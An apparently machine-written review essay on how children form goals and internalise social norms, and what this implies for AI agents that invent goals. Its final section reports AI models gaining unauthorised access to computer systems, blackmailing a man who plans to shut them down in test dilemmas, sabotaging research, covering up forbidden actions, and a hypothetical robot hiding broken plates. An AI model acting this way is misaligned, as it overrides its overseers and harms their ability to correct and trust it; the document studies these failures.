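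People who unlocked more of the game's achievements tended to experience a wider variety of situations and to reach more situations in which their choice of action affected what happened next. A measure of how much new information their actions gave them was not linked to achievements, perhaps because players can learn something by trying many useless actions.

Ten of the children talked to themselves enough for their remarks to be analysed. The most relevant result is that those who devoted a larger share of their remarks to goals, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. Asking questions had no such link, and neither did stating goals among adults. This result is more relevant to Vygotsky's view than most research on private speech because the children chose what to do.

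However, the study included only ten children, and the researchers did not correct for testing several correlations. Most of the children had also played Minecraft, and a child who already knows that she needs wood to make a table is more likely both to say so and to make the table. Lidayan and colleagues call the result preliminary and want a larger study with the analysis planned in advance.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, controlled what people heard. They had 120 adults and a computer model learn simple video games without being told the rules. A third of the adults had no advice, a third read advice from an earlier human player and a third read advice from the model. The model weighs advice against its own experience with the rule

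P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T),

where T is a possible set of game rules, E is what has happened so far, L is the advice and ∝ means "is proportional to". The model finds a set of rules more believable if it makes the observed events likely, if someone who believed those rules would probably have written that advice, and if the rules are simple. A language model estimates how likely the advice is.

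Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. It also changed how they explored. In one game, a human player and a model received false advice that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided the blocks completely for the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average. Colas and colleagues compare this with Bonawitz and colleagues' (2011) finding that teaching can limit children's own exploration.

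This experiment is good evidence that other people's words change exploration, because the researchers assigned the advice at random and measured what the players did. But the players were adults who already knew they were trying to win, so the words mainly taught them the rules.

### A study to separate the three views

Researchers could combine these methods in a study of children aged four and five. Each child would play a tablet game with sand in several colours and two kinds of object, called mobs and tams. Any sand makes a mob glow, but only blue sand makes a tam glow. The objects are invented because many children already know facts about real ones, such as that plants need water.

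In the first half, children can move mobs and tams, but sand appears only in scenes without tams, so nobody can light a tam by accident. The researchers randomly assign children to one of three groups:

- Sentences: a voice describes what the child has just done, such as "you moved the tam" or "you lit the mob".
- Single words: the voice gives each of these outcomes its own made-up name, with no parts in common.
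- Chimes: a sound marks the same outcomes, without words.

In the second half, the voice and chimes stop, and sand and tams appear together for the first time. The main question is how many children try to light a tam. Only the sentences have parts that a child could recombine to describe this goal.

Random assignment should make the groups similar in maturity, which answers part of the reviewer's objection. The study would still test only the effect of hearing descriptions, because all the children would already have learned to talk.

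Asking children about their goals during the game might prompt them to put a goal into words, so two people who don't know which group a child is in could instead watch a silent recording and note what she seems to be trying to do. They could then write each goal as a short program, as Davidson and colleagues did for adults' invented games, and use the programs to look for the same goals in the agents' behaviour. A separate transcript would show whether a child said "light the tam" before or after she first tried it.

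The agents should play first, so that the researchers can publish the predictions before testing any children. One agent would imagine goals by swapping words, a second would be the same but unable to imagine goals, and a third would have no language and choose goals by learning progress. All three would need some wordless goals, as DECSTR has, because IMAGINE would have nothing meaningful to aim for if it heard only chimes. The agents would also need much more practice than children, so the researchers should compare the differences between groups rather than the raw scores.

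| View | Trying to light a tam | Repeating outcomes from the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Words help create goals (Vygotsky) | More common after sentences than after single words or chimes | More common after sentences or single words than after chimes |
| Goals come from curiosity and play | About equally common in all groups | Depends on learning progress, not on the group |
| Language mainly conveys goals | No more common after sentences than after single words | More common after sentences or single words, because naming an outcome suggests that adults care about it |

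With about 60 children in each group, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 30 per cent of the children who hear chimes try to light a tam and 55 per cent of those who hear sentences do. The sentence group might instead try it less often than the others, if hearing some outcomes described makes children think that only those are worth trying.

Even if children who heard sentences did better, that would not prove they swap words as IMAGINE does. Hearing "you moved the mob" and "you moved the tam" might make the two objects seem alike, so that a child expects sand to work on both. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could show children a new effect on a mob after the game and ask whether it would also happen to a tam. If the sentence group were no more likely than the other children to say yes, but had still tried to light more tams, recombining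 words would be the better explanation.

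## How children come to treat social norms as their own

A child who hears an adult describe an outcome may learn that it is possible, but she may also conclude that people are supposed to bring it about. Other people can therefore limit a child's goals as well as suggest new ones, and children come to apply some of those limits to themselves.

Suppose a father tells his daughter not to touch the cakes before a party. She may know the rule and eat one anyway, or she may leave the cakes alone while he is in the kitchen and take one when he goes out. She has internalised the norm only if she leaves them alone even when nobody could find out, because she thinks one shouldn't take them.

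Young children often know a norm but don't follow it. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children aged three to eight some stickers they could share with another child. Even the youngest said they ought to share equally, but children under about seven tended to keep more for themselves. These younger children also tended to predict that they would keep more, so they weren't just overestimating their self-control.

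Following a norm is also different from behaving as people usually do. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, point out that even if most people go to the bakery on Saturday mornings, nobody has to. A norm sets a standard that an action can fail to meet, gives people a reason to meet it, and applies to everyone in the same position. Norms also depend on context. You may hit your opponent in a boxing ring, for example, but not a colleague in the office. Someone can also act in line with a norm without following it, as when a toddler makes a legal chess move by pushing a pawn one square forward but isn't playing chess.

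### Willing and reluctant compliance

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska looked for early signs of internalisation in the way children obey. In committed compliance, a child takes on her mother's aim and pursues it eagerly without reminders. In situational compliance, she cooperates half-heartedly and only while her mother keeps prompting her.

*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months of age. Each mother asked her child to tidy up a large pile of toys and told the child not to touch some very attractive toys on a low shelf. Observers classified the child's behaviour in each 30-second interval. They recorded committed compliance if a child moved from one pile to the next unprompted, or looked at the forbidden toys, said something like "no touch" and turned away. They recorded situational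 compliance if a child stopped touching the forbidden toys when told to but was soon hovering around the shelf again.

| Task and type of compliance | 14 months | 22 months | 33 months | 45 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying up, committed | 14% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| Tidying up, situational | 14% | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Leaving toys alone, committed | 40% | 78% | 90% | 85% |
| Leaving toys alone, situational | 9% | 9% | 4% | 4% |

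The figures for the forbidden toys cover only the time when the child was paying attention to the toys. For most of the remaining time in both tasks, the child wasn't complying. Even at nearly four, children found it much harder to keep doing something dull than to resist something attractive.

Kochanska and colleagues then tested the children without their mothers. At 33 and 45 months, each child had five minutes to finish the tidying alone. At every age, the child also spent eight minutes with the forbidden toys and a boring sorting task, while the mother sat behind a closed door. After a minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the toys and left.

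Children who had shown more committed compliance with their mothers followed the rules better when their mothers were absent. Situational compliance had no such link, and children who showed more of it around the forbidden toys were more likely to play with the toys when alone. These links remained after the researchers accounted for how forcefully mothers exerted control. But children who tidied up willingly were not especially good at leaving the toys alone, or vice versa, so children seem to internalise particular kinds of demand rather than become obedient in general.

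Children who keep a rule when alone may still not think it is right. The mother was in the next room, and fearful children showed more committed compliance with the prohibition, though not with tidying, so some children may have obeyed just out of caution. A child who enjoys tidying will also do it whether or not anyone is there. The families studied were nearly all white and lived in eastern Iowa.

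In an earlier study, *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, Kochanska and Aksan likewise found that committed compliance in toddlers predicted internalisation at preschool age, while situational compliance did not. Kochanska suspects that children who often comply willingly come to think of themselves as good and then act accordingly. Kochanska (2002) tested this explanation in *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, and it fitted the data only for boys and only for prohibitions.

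### From a shared goal to "how we do it"

Kochanska's work begins with a parent who wants something from a child, while Michael Tomasello thinks norms grow out of doing things together. As Schmidt and Rakoczy describe his account, infants begin to understand that other people have goals when they are about one, and start to share goals with a partner in their second year. If two children are carrying a box together, each has a part and can see when the other is doing theirs badly. The standard comes from the task, so it applies equally to both. Later, children extend such standards from "you and me" to the whole group, including people they have never met, and start to talk about how "we" do things or how "one" does them.

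An experiment with three-year-olds supports the early part of this account. In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, some children agreed to do a puzzle with a puppet, while others did their own puzzle beside it. Those who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet when it fell behind and to help it when something went wrong, but they were not clearly more likely to share the rewards equally.

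The main evidence for the move to "we" is that children correct people whose mistakes don't affect them. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions* dates this to about the age of three, and finds no sign that other apes enforce group norms. Three-year-olds also protest more when a member of their own group breaks the rules of a game than when an outsider does, but they object to harmful behaviour from either. Tomasello would expect this if children see the rules of a game as their group's own way of doing things.

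### Correcting a puppet

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) developed the standard experiment. They showed 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds in Germany a new game called "daxing", in which a player used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The experimenter also tilted the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the comparison condition, the experimenter presented both methods as equally acceptable and Max did not say he was daxing.

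Three-year-olds told Max that he was doing it wrong more often when tilting was a mistake, saying things like "It does not go like this!" Two-year-olds did not reliably use such language more often when tilting was a mistake, but they did object or give him orders more often, such as "Take the stick!"

A second experiment, with 24 other three-year-olds, made the two conditions more alike. All the children learned a game that used building blocks. Max then said either that he would dax or that he would rather build than dax, and in both cases he built with the blocks. The children protested much more when he had said he would dax. They therefore weren't objecting to building itself, and seemed to understand that the rules applied only to someone who was playing.

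All these sessions included warm-up tasks in which Max made obvious mistakes, and children who corrected him then also tended to protest later. The warm-up may have taught them that correcting Max was part of the fun, although that wouldn't explain why they corrected him more in one condition. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) questions how much such protests can reveal about norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the fixed rules of a game are a poor model of everyday norms, which people constantly negotiate.

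Three-year-olds can also see a norm where there isn't one. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested whether children need any teaching to infer a norm. As Schmidt and Rakoczy describe the procedure, three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take some junk out of a bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. When someone else later handled the junk differently, the children protested. They did not protest if the stranger had seemed to act by accident.

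### Rules children make up

In these experiments, an adult always acted first. Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello (2014), in *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, studied what happened when 54 five-year-olds had no adult to follow. Groups of three played with a four-metre marble run that needed a child at each of three points. If at least 10 of the 20 marbles reached a red bucket, everyone won a prize. The experimenters told the children the goal, pretended not to know how the run worked, and left the room. Each group played seven rounds a day for two days. On the third day, each of the 18 children who had played these rounds played with two newcomers.

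On the first day, children used words like "must" mostly to talk about the goal, such as where the marbles had to go. On the third day, the experienced children used them mainly to tell newcomers how to play. Almost all general statements, such as "that's how one must do it", were made on the third day. Children presented their own way of playing as the way to play, rather than suggesting it or explaining that they had played that way before.

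Some of this language may have described the equipment, since the marbles got lost unless someone put a hand in the right place. But one group of boys invented a rule that the run did not require. In the fourth round, one of them insisted that any marble that missed the bucket had to go back to the start, where they risked losing it. His partners went along with this, and all three later taught the rule to newcomers. Like the children who took the spiral path to the stickers, they had made the game harder for themselves, but they also expected others to do the same.

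A girl in another group proposed collecting four marbles before moving them to the measuring tube. Her partners refused, and she did not teach this to newcomers. These are single cases, but they fit other work that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe. Three-year-olds enforced a new game rule if everyone had agreed to it, but not if anyone had objected, even when 90 per cent of the group was in favour. Agreement with others can't be essential, though, because children enforce rules they made up alone about as much as rules they made with a partner. This is hard to explain with an account that starts with shared goals.

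### Reward, punishment and reasons

Reward and punishment offer a simpler explanation. A child told off for hitting may come to feel uneasy when she is about to hit, and stop. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), Cecilia Heyes explains even the protests against puppets this way. Children expect approval or a warm feeling when a familiar action comes next, and are annoyed when it doesn't. They have also learned that "no", "stop" and "must" are "pushy words" that get other people to change what they are doing. On this account, a three-year-old can say "must" without any idea of a norm, and real normative thinking comes later.

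Heyes has a point about the snail shell, because children who had seen one person do something once had no evidence that it was customary. Her explanation can also account for the building blocks, since a child who has just heard Max say he will dax doesn't expect him to build. As one test, she suggests making the right and wrong actions equally familiar. It is harder to see what reward the boys expected from a rule that could make them lose marbles, though they may have enjoyed the extra challenge.

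Kochanska and colleagues found that children of more forceful mothers, if anything, kept rules less well when alone. This is evidence against punishment being the main cause of internalisation, though mothers may also become more forceful with defiant children. Infants also obey some kinds of prohibition more readily than others. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* reports that infants complied at once 59 per cent of the time when their mothers told them not to hurt someone, compared with 42 per cent when the danger was to themselves and 46 per cent when the problem was practical, such as making a mess. The difference remained when the mother did not physically intervene, although her tone of voice could still explain it.

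Martin Hoffman thought parents' explanations mattered more than their power. If a boy pushes his sister, his mother can point out that she is crying because he hurt her. This makes him feel for her and see that he caused her distress. Hoffman thought the mother should press hard enough to get the boy's attention, but not so hard that he thinks only about the threat to himself. Over time, the boy remembers the reason but forgets who gave it, so it seems to be his own idea.

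Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow (1994) argued that before a child takes on a parent's norm as her own, she has to understand what the parent means and decide to accept it. She is more likely to understand a clear and consistent message. Whether she accepts it depends on whether it seems fair, whether she wants to please the parent, and whether she feels that she is choosing for herself. An explanation can therefore fail because it confused the child, or because she understood it and disagreed. Most of the evidence on parents' explanations is correlational, and children's behaviour may also affect how much parents explain, since parents probably find it easier to reason with children who listen.

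### From outside pressure to endorsement

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which classifies the reasons people follow norms. A boy who does his homework to avoid losing his tablet is under external regulation. If he does it because he would otherwise feel ashamed, the regulation is introjected, because he puts the pressure on himself. If he does it because he thinks learning to read matters, the regulation is identified, and if that belief fits with the rest of his values, the regulation is integrated. Deci and Ryan do not think a child has to pass through these types in order, although people often call them stages, so a boy could value reading from the start.

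A child who leaves a forbidden toy alone when nobody else is in the room may be acting from guilt (introjected regulation) or from agreement with the rule (identified regulation). Kochanska's observers came closer to telling the two apart by recording whether children seemed eager. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui* (2026) applies the distinction to a traditional Chinese primer that tells children to accept their parents' rebukes and warns that bad conduct shames their parents. The article argues that such lessons can teach consideration, but can also make a child obey out of guilt or fear of being unworthy. It analyses the text and proposes how the lessons might work, but does not measure their effect on children.

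Rewards create a related problem when a child already wants to do something. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) chose 51 children aged three to five who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw to win a certificate with a gold seal and ribbon, some received the certificate as a surprise afterwards, and some got nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were available in the classroom during free play.

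| What happened earlier | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected a certificate | 8.6% |
| Received a surprise certificate | 18.1% |
| Received no certificate | 16.7% |

The certificate itself didn't put children off drawing, since those who got it as a surprise kept drawing. Lepper and colleagues thought that children who had drawn for a reward came to see drawing as something to do for a reward. The children might instead have been disappointed that this time there was nothing to win.

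Many later experiments have found a similar effect. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined the results of 128 experiments and found that expected prizes and payments reduced people's later interest, more so in children than in students. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) reviewed much the same literature but found harm mainly when people already liked the task and the reward did not depend on doing it well. They also found that rewards could increase interest in dull tasks. Warneken and Tomasello (2008) found that 20-month-olds who had received toys for helping an adult later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing.

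Rewards are riskier for sharing and helping, which children often do unprompted, than for tidying up, which few enjoy, because a reward can weaken motivation a child already has. A prize may make a dull chore more attractive without convincing the child that she ought to do it.

### Across cultures

*Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 376 children aged five to eight in eight large- and small-scale societies. Each child learned to sort objects by one rule and then watched another child apparently break it. Children in all eight societies intervened, and their interventions predicted whether the other child switched to the observer's rule. Societies differed in how often children intervened and whether they relied more on words, gestures or taking over.

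*Children will confront their peers, but how they do so varies* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that rural children protested at least as much as urban children. The researchers had expected less open correction in small rural communities, where gossip and reputation might enforce norms instead. Correcting others is therefore unlikely to be a habit peculiar to Western nurseries, but by age five, children everywhere have had years to learn it from the people around them.

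### Bad norms and refused norms

A child who readily assumes that people should do what she sees them do can learn a culture quickly, but she will also pick up pointless or harmful customs. Schmidt and Rakoczy cite experiments in which children learn that most members of an invented group, the "Hibbles", wear red, and then say that a new Hibble should wear red too. A child who notices that most nurses she meets are women could make the same mistake and conclude that nurses should be women.

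Children can also adopt a norm of treating outsiders badly. Nesdale and colleagues (2005) put 197 Australian children aged seven and nine into teams for a drawing competition and told them that their team either welcomed outsiders or kept them out. Although the children had belonged to their team for only a few minutes, they showed the most prejudice towards the other team when their own team excluded outsiders and the other team seemed to threaten it.

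Children are selective about which norms they accept. Preschoolers in a study by Friedrich and Schmidt (2022) agreed to and enforced a norm of sharing, but not a selfish one. In interviews, children of three and four treat harming someone as more serious than breaking a convention, and think harm is wrong even if no rule forbids it. This gives them some basis for rejecting a bad rule, though they may still accept a norm whose harm is less visible.

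Refusing a norm can be a sign of development too. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a review of many studies, notes that some resistance to parents reflects a child's growing independence, while very frequent resistance can point to problems at home or difficulty controlling emotions. With other children, resistance often leads to bargaining. In *Children's Norm Enforcement in Their Interactions With Peers*, Köymen, Lieven and colleagues (2014) studied pairs of children aged three to seven. Without telling them, they gave the two children in each pair different rules for sorting the same objects, one by colour and the other by shape. Three-year-olds were more likely than older children to enforce their rule even when there was no conflict to resolve. They were also more likely to present it as a fact about how the game works, which leaves less room for compromise.

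### Do norms change what children want to do?

Most of this research concerns how children pursue a goal that someone else has set. Adults set the goals in both the daxing game and the red bucket task, and even the boys' rule about stray marbles only changed how they pursued the goal. Fewer experiments have examined whether norms affect which goals children choose.

In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half picked the items they wanted to use at a pretend tea party, and then heard someone recommend different ones. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker described what people always do at tea parties than when she described what she liked, but they still did so only 28 per cent of the time. It made no difference whether the speaker was an adult or a child.

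Norms about gender can have a larger effect. Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017) described two new games to six- and seven-year-olds. Girls were less interested than boys in a game for children who are "really, really smart", but about equally interested in one for children who try really hard. At five, girls were as interested as boys in the game for smart children. Between five and seven, girls also became less likely than boys to think of their own sex as brilliant, which may explain their lower interest in that game. This is a belief about what girls are like rather than a rule about what they should do, but children who infer how members of a group should behave from how most of them do behave may not separate the two.

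The way an adult states a norm can also affect whether children want to do the activity it governs. Koestner and colleagues (1984) asked six- and seven-year-olds to keep the paints tidy while they made a picture. Some were given this as an order about being good, while others were given the reason for it and an acknowledgement that splashing paint around can be fun. Afterwards, the children who were given the order chose to paint less than those who were given the reason.

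Children don't always prefer goals they have chosen themselves. Iyengar and Lepper (1999) gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. White American children worked longest on puzzles they had picked, while Asian American children worked longest when they believed their mothers had picked for them. Deci and Ryan would say that the Asian American children had made their mothers' wishes their own. The result is hard to explain if any choice by someone else feels like pressure.

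None of these experiments shows whether a norm makes a child reject a goal she has thought of or stops her from thinking of it. Bradbard and colleagues (1986) found one way a norm could stop her from thinking of it. They put unfamiliar objects in boxes and told children aged four to nine that some were for girls and others for boys. Children explored the objects described as for the other sex less, and a week later they remembered less about them, even when offered a reward for remembering. A girl who has never handled a tool because she was told it is for boys will know little about what it can do, so she is less likely to think of making something with it.

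## What human goal formation suggests for goals that machines invent

Suppose a household robot makes up goals as IMAGINE does, by swapping words between sentences. It has learned "open the drawer", "open the cupboard" and "empty the drawer", and from these it makes "empty the cupboard". Its arm can lift plates, and its reward function can distinguish an empty cupboard from a full one, so it empties the cupboard and leaves the owner's crockery all over the floor.

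People could ask whether a goal that a machine invents is meaningful, achievable and acceptable. A goal is meaningful if its words describe a possible kind of outcome, which "empty the fork" does not. It is achievable if the agent can bring about that outcome. It is acceptable if the people it affects have no good reason to object.

Autotelic agents have some ways of dealing with meaningless or impossible goals. An agent that follows learning progress, for example, will stop prioritizing a goal if it never gets better at it. But nothing in IMAGINE's design checks whether a goal is acceptable. The empty cupboard looks the same whether the owner is moving house or has just put her shopping away, and the robot's reward depends only on how it looks.

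How the robot empties the cupboard matters too. IMAGINE's reward function depends only on the final scene, so stacking the plates on a table and dropping them on the floor would earn the same reward. Hindsight learning could make this worse. If the robot breaks a plate along the way and knows the sentence "break the plate", it can count the accident as a success at that goal and learn from it.

Language models already do things that are achievable but not acceptable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" for incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

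Researchers have different ideas about how an agent could learn what is acceptable. It might absorb norms from human language and culture, learn them from people's disapproval, or work within purposes people have stated in advance.

### Picking up norms from culture

Colas and colleagues favour the first idea in their 2022 proposal, and IMAGINE shows how a small part of it could happen. People mostly describe objects and what one can do with them, so goals made from their descriptions will also be about objects and what one can do with them. Colas and colleagues conclude that the agent takes on some of the culture's biases without anyone teaching it those biases.

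But learning what people talk about is different from learning what they allow. The robot learned both "empty" and "cupboard" from what people had said to it.

A language model has learned from far more text, including laws, advice columns and stories about people who went through someone else's belongings. The robot could probably learn from it that owners dislike finding their plates on the floor. Colas and colleagues think autotelic agents should draw on such models, but they warn that the models repeat falsehoods and harmful biases, so agents that rely on them could reinforce stereotypes. They also warn that culture can lead a learner to give up too early on a good idea, as when support for the theory that the sun goes round the earth delayed acceptance of the correct one.

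Colas and colleagues want agents to learn to think critically, as children do, by testing what they have heard and revising it. This works well for facts. A robot that learns from a language model that knives are usually in the kitchen can go and look. If it also learns that one shouldn't read other people's diaries, it can't test this by reading one, because doing so may have no bad consequences even if the norm is right. An agent that revised its beliefs about norms in this way could discard ones it ought to keep.

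They also suspect that exposure to culture may not be enough. Designers may have to build in some of what Michael Tomasello thinks children bring to social life, such as a readiness to share goals with a partner.

### Learning norms from disapproval

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) tested whether simulated agents could develop norms by punishing one another. In one of their two games, the agents eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same colour, but planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green.

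Each agent takes on the colour of the berries it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can see which agents have been planting. An agent can also zap a nearby agent, freezing it for 25 steps. If the frozen agent is zapped again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and leaves the game for a while.

Vinitsky and colleagues gave every agent in a game information about all the zapping, which the agents used to predict what the group would punish. Agents got a bonus for zapping when they predicted disapproval, and a penalty for zapping at other times. Over 20 runs, these groups tended to settle on one main colour and earned more than groups of ordinary learning agents, even after losses from the punishments. They didn't zap noticeably more often, so the gain must have come from what they punished.

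Agents can develop shared norms from one another's disapproval, but these norms aren't always good. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who planted nothing, the others learned to do the same.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the agents from updating their predictions partway through training. When the updates continued in the other game, which involved cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose and then fell. Perhaps agents stop punishing a behaviour once it has disappeared, so they get no more examples of it and forget that the group disapproves. A household robot could have similar trouble with the norms that people follow most reliably, since it would rarely see anyone break them.

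Learning from disapproval is especially difficult with invented goals, because nobody has had a chance to disapprove of them. The robot would have to empty the cupboard before it could learn that it shouldn't. It could also mistake silence for approval. In the berry game, an agent that could zap another but doesn't counts as approving, so if a guest were too polite to complain, the robot would learn that it had done nothing wrong.

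Another set of simulations, in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), included no punishment or approval. The agents learned the rules, but the experiments did not address what would motivate them to obey. Many preschoolers likewise know that they should share their stickers equally but still keep most of them. The paper points out that punishment can help with both learning and motivation, because it is evidence that a norm exists and a reason to obey it.

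### Stating purposes in advance

People could also tell a robot beforehand what they want from it. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, call this giving the robot a purpose. They worry that a robot guided only by curiosity will spend its time learning things nobody needs. It might also search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room.

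One of their examples of a purpose is "fruits sorted into different containers". The robot forms its own version of the purpose and uses it to find suitable goals wherever it is. In one kitchen that might mean putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate, and in another, bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case. Formally, a purpose is the set of outcomes p for which

u(p) ≠ 0,

where u(p) measures how much the user wants that outcome. If u(p) is negative, the user wants the robot to avoid the outcome, and Baldassarre and colleagues call this an avoidance purpose.

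They illustrate the idea with an imagined robot and have not tested it in an experiment. The user wants the robot to visit people during the day and gives each visit a value of 1. The robot also visits someone at night, which doesn't affect its score because the user never mentioned nights. The user then adds a rule against visiting at night, with a value of −10, and gives recharging at night a value of up to 1. The next time the robot both visits someone and recharges at night, it scores −10 + 1 = −9.

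As this example shows, stated purposes cover only what somebody has thought of. The goal "Empty the cupboard" would have a value of zero until the owner came home and saw the mess. She could give the robot a broader rule, such as not to disturb other people's things, but the robot would then have to work out what counts as disturbing them. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that a user and a robot can agree on a sentence and still connect it with different situations.

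Adding up values can also go wrong. If waking someone at night let the robot earn eleven extra points, it would still gain a point after the penalty of ten. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that designers could instead rank the robot's aims, so that it has to satisfy its safety and ethical aims fully before any others count. This would stop it from waking someone to earn points, but a robot with an absolute rule against visiting at night wouldn't come if that person called for help.

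Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, built a system that turns spoken or written purposes into numbers a robot can use. One language model rewrites the user's request and asks questions until she confirms that it is right. A second model breaks the request into separate results. A third writes a formula for each result, called a drive, which falls to zero when the robot achieves it. To move a red apple to the right-hand side of a table, for example, the formula is

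drive = max(0, 0.5 − x),

where x is the apple's position from left to right. At x = 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and anywhere beyond 0.5 it is zero.

The researchers tested the system on 45 vague requests for three tabletop tasks, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They measured how close each request was in meaning to an ideal description, on a scale where 1 means identical. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. After questioning the user, the model produced descriptions that scored consistently high on all three tasks, and higher than those it produced without asking questions. Showing it a picture of the intended result reduced the average conversation from 4.5 rounds to 3.

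Asking questions therefore helps a robot find out what its user means, but a clear request can still be unacceptable, for example if a user asks the robot to read her flatmate's letters. The formulas can also leave out things that people take for granted. The formula for the red apple, taken literally, would be satisfied if the apple rolled off the right-hand edge of the table.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues also noticed that the system produced much the same formulas each time when a purpose was clear, but often different ones when the purpose was ambiguous. They suggest that the robot could ask the user again when the formulas differ. The same approach might work for acceptability, which they did not test. The robot could judge "empty the cupboard" several times, imagining slightly different circumstances, and consult the owner if its verdicts differed.

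### Examples and reasons

None of these approaches can anticipate every goal, so it matters whether an agent can apply the norms it has learned to new situations. Some of the best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested several ways to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail a man who plans to shut it down, because it has learned that he is having an affair. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

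| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| About three times as much text of that kind | 1% |
| Good advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little by themselves. Adding reasons helped much more, even though the assistant behaved well in both sets of examples. The advice conversations were perhaps the most surprising success, because the user faced the dilemma and the model did not have to act. They also worked with about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas.

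Kutasov and colleagues then checked the models' behaviour more broadly, and the model trained on advice did best. Training on dilemmas like those in the original test did not reduce misbehaviour in this broader check. Such training could therefore be dangerous, because it makes a model look safer on the test than it is elsewhere.

The fall from 15 to 3 per cent is the clearest evidence that reasons help, because the dilemmas were so similar. The advice differed from the other training in several ways. Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, so the quality of the advice mattered a lot.

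The study also suggests that models absorb norms from culture, including from stories about murderous computers. Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved partly because they fell back on expectations about AI picked up before their safety training, most likely from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a different name. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

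Even after this kind of training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models haven't fully adopted Claude's character. The gap resembles the difference between a child who can state a rule and one who accepts it, though a model's behavior under temptation is better evidence than its answers about its beliefs.

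Models have also misbehaved outside fictional dilemmas. Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents don't show which kind of training failed, but Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests could miss situations in which Claude would do harm. They experimented mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and don't know how well the methods will work on more capable ones.

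Lindsey is also concerned that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. IMAGINE's goals are sentences, so a person can read them before the agent acts on them. A more capable agent might pursue a goal it never puts into words, and its owner would then have no written goal to object to.

None of these experiments let the model invent its own goal. The researchers gave it a goal and an incentive to pursue that goal in a bad way, so the results are better evidence of how a model pursues goals than of which goals it would choose. Most experiments on children's norms have the same limitation.

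### What children have that agents may lack

Colas and colleagues suggest that people should choose the culture they give language models as carefully as they raise their children. But children also learn norms in circumstances that an agent may not share.

| Children's circumstances | How an agent may differ | Evidence in machines |
|---|---|---|
| They depend on the people who teach them | It may need nothing from its owner | Inference only, though Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a robot with a social need |
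| They have lasting relationships | It may forget each person after a task | Inference only |
| Breaking norms costs them something | It may lose nothing | Vinitsky and colleagues tested punishment in simulated games |
| They have little power while they learn | It may have full strength or access from the start | Inference only |

A two-year-old needs her parents to feed and comfort her, so their displeasure matters to her whatever she thinks of their rules. Designers could try to give a robot a similar need. The robot that Baldassarre and colleagues imagine gets a reward for being with a smiling person, which might make it pay attention to its owner's feelings. But it would also have a reason to hide any plates it broke so that its owner keeps smiling.

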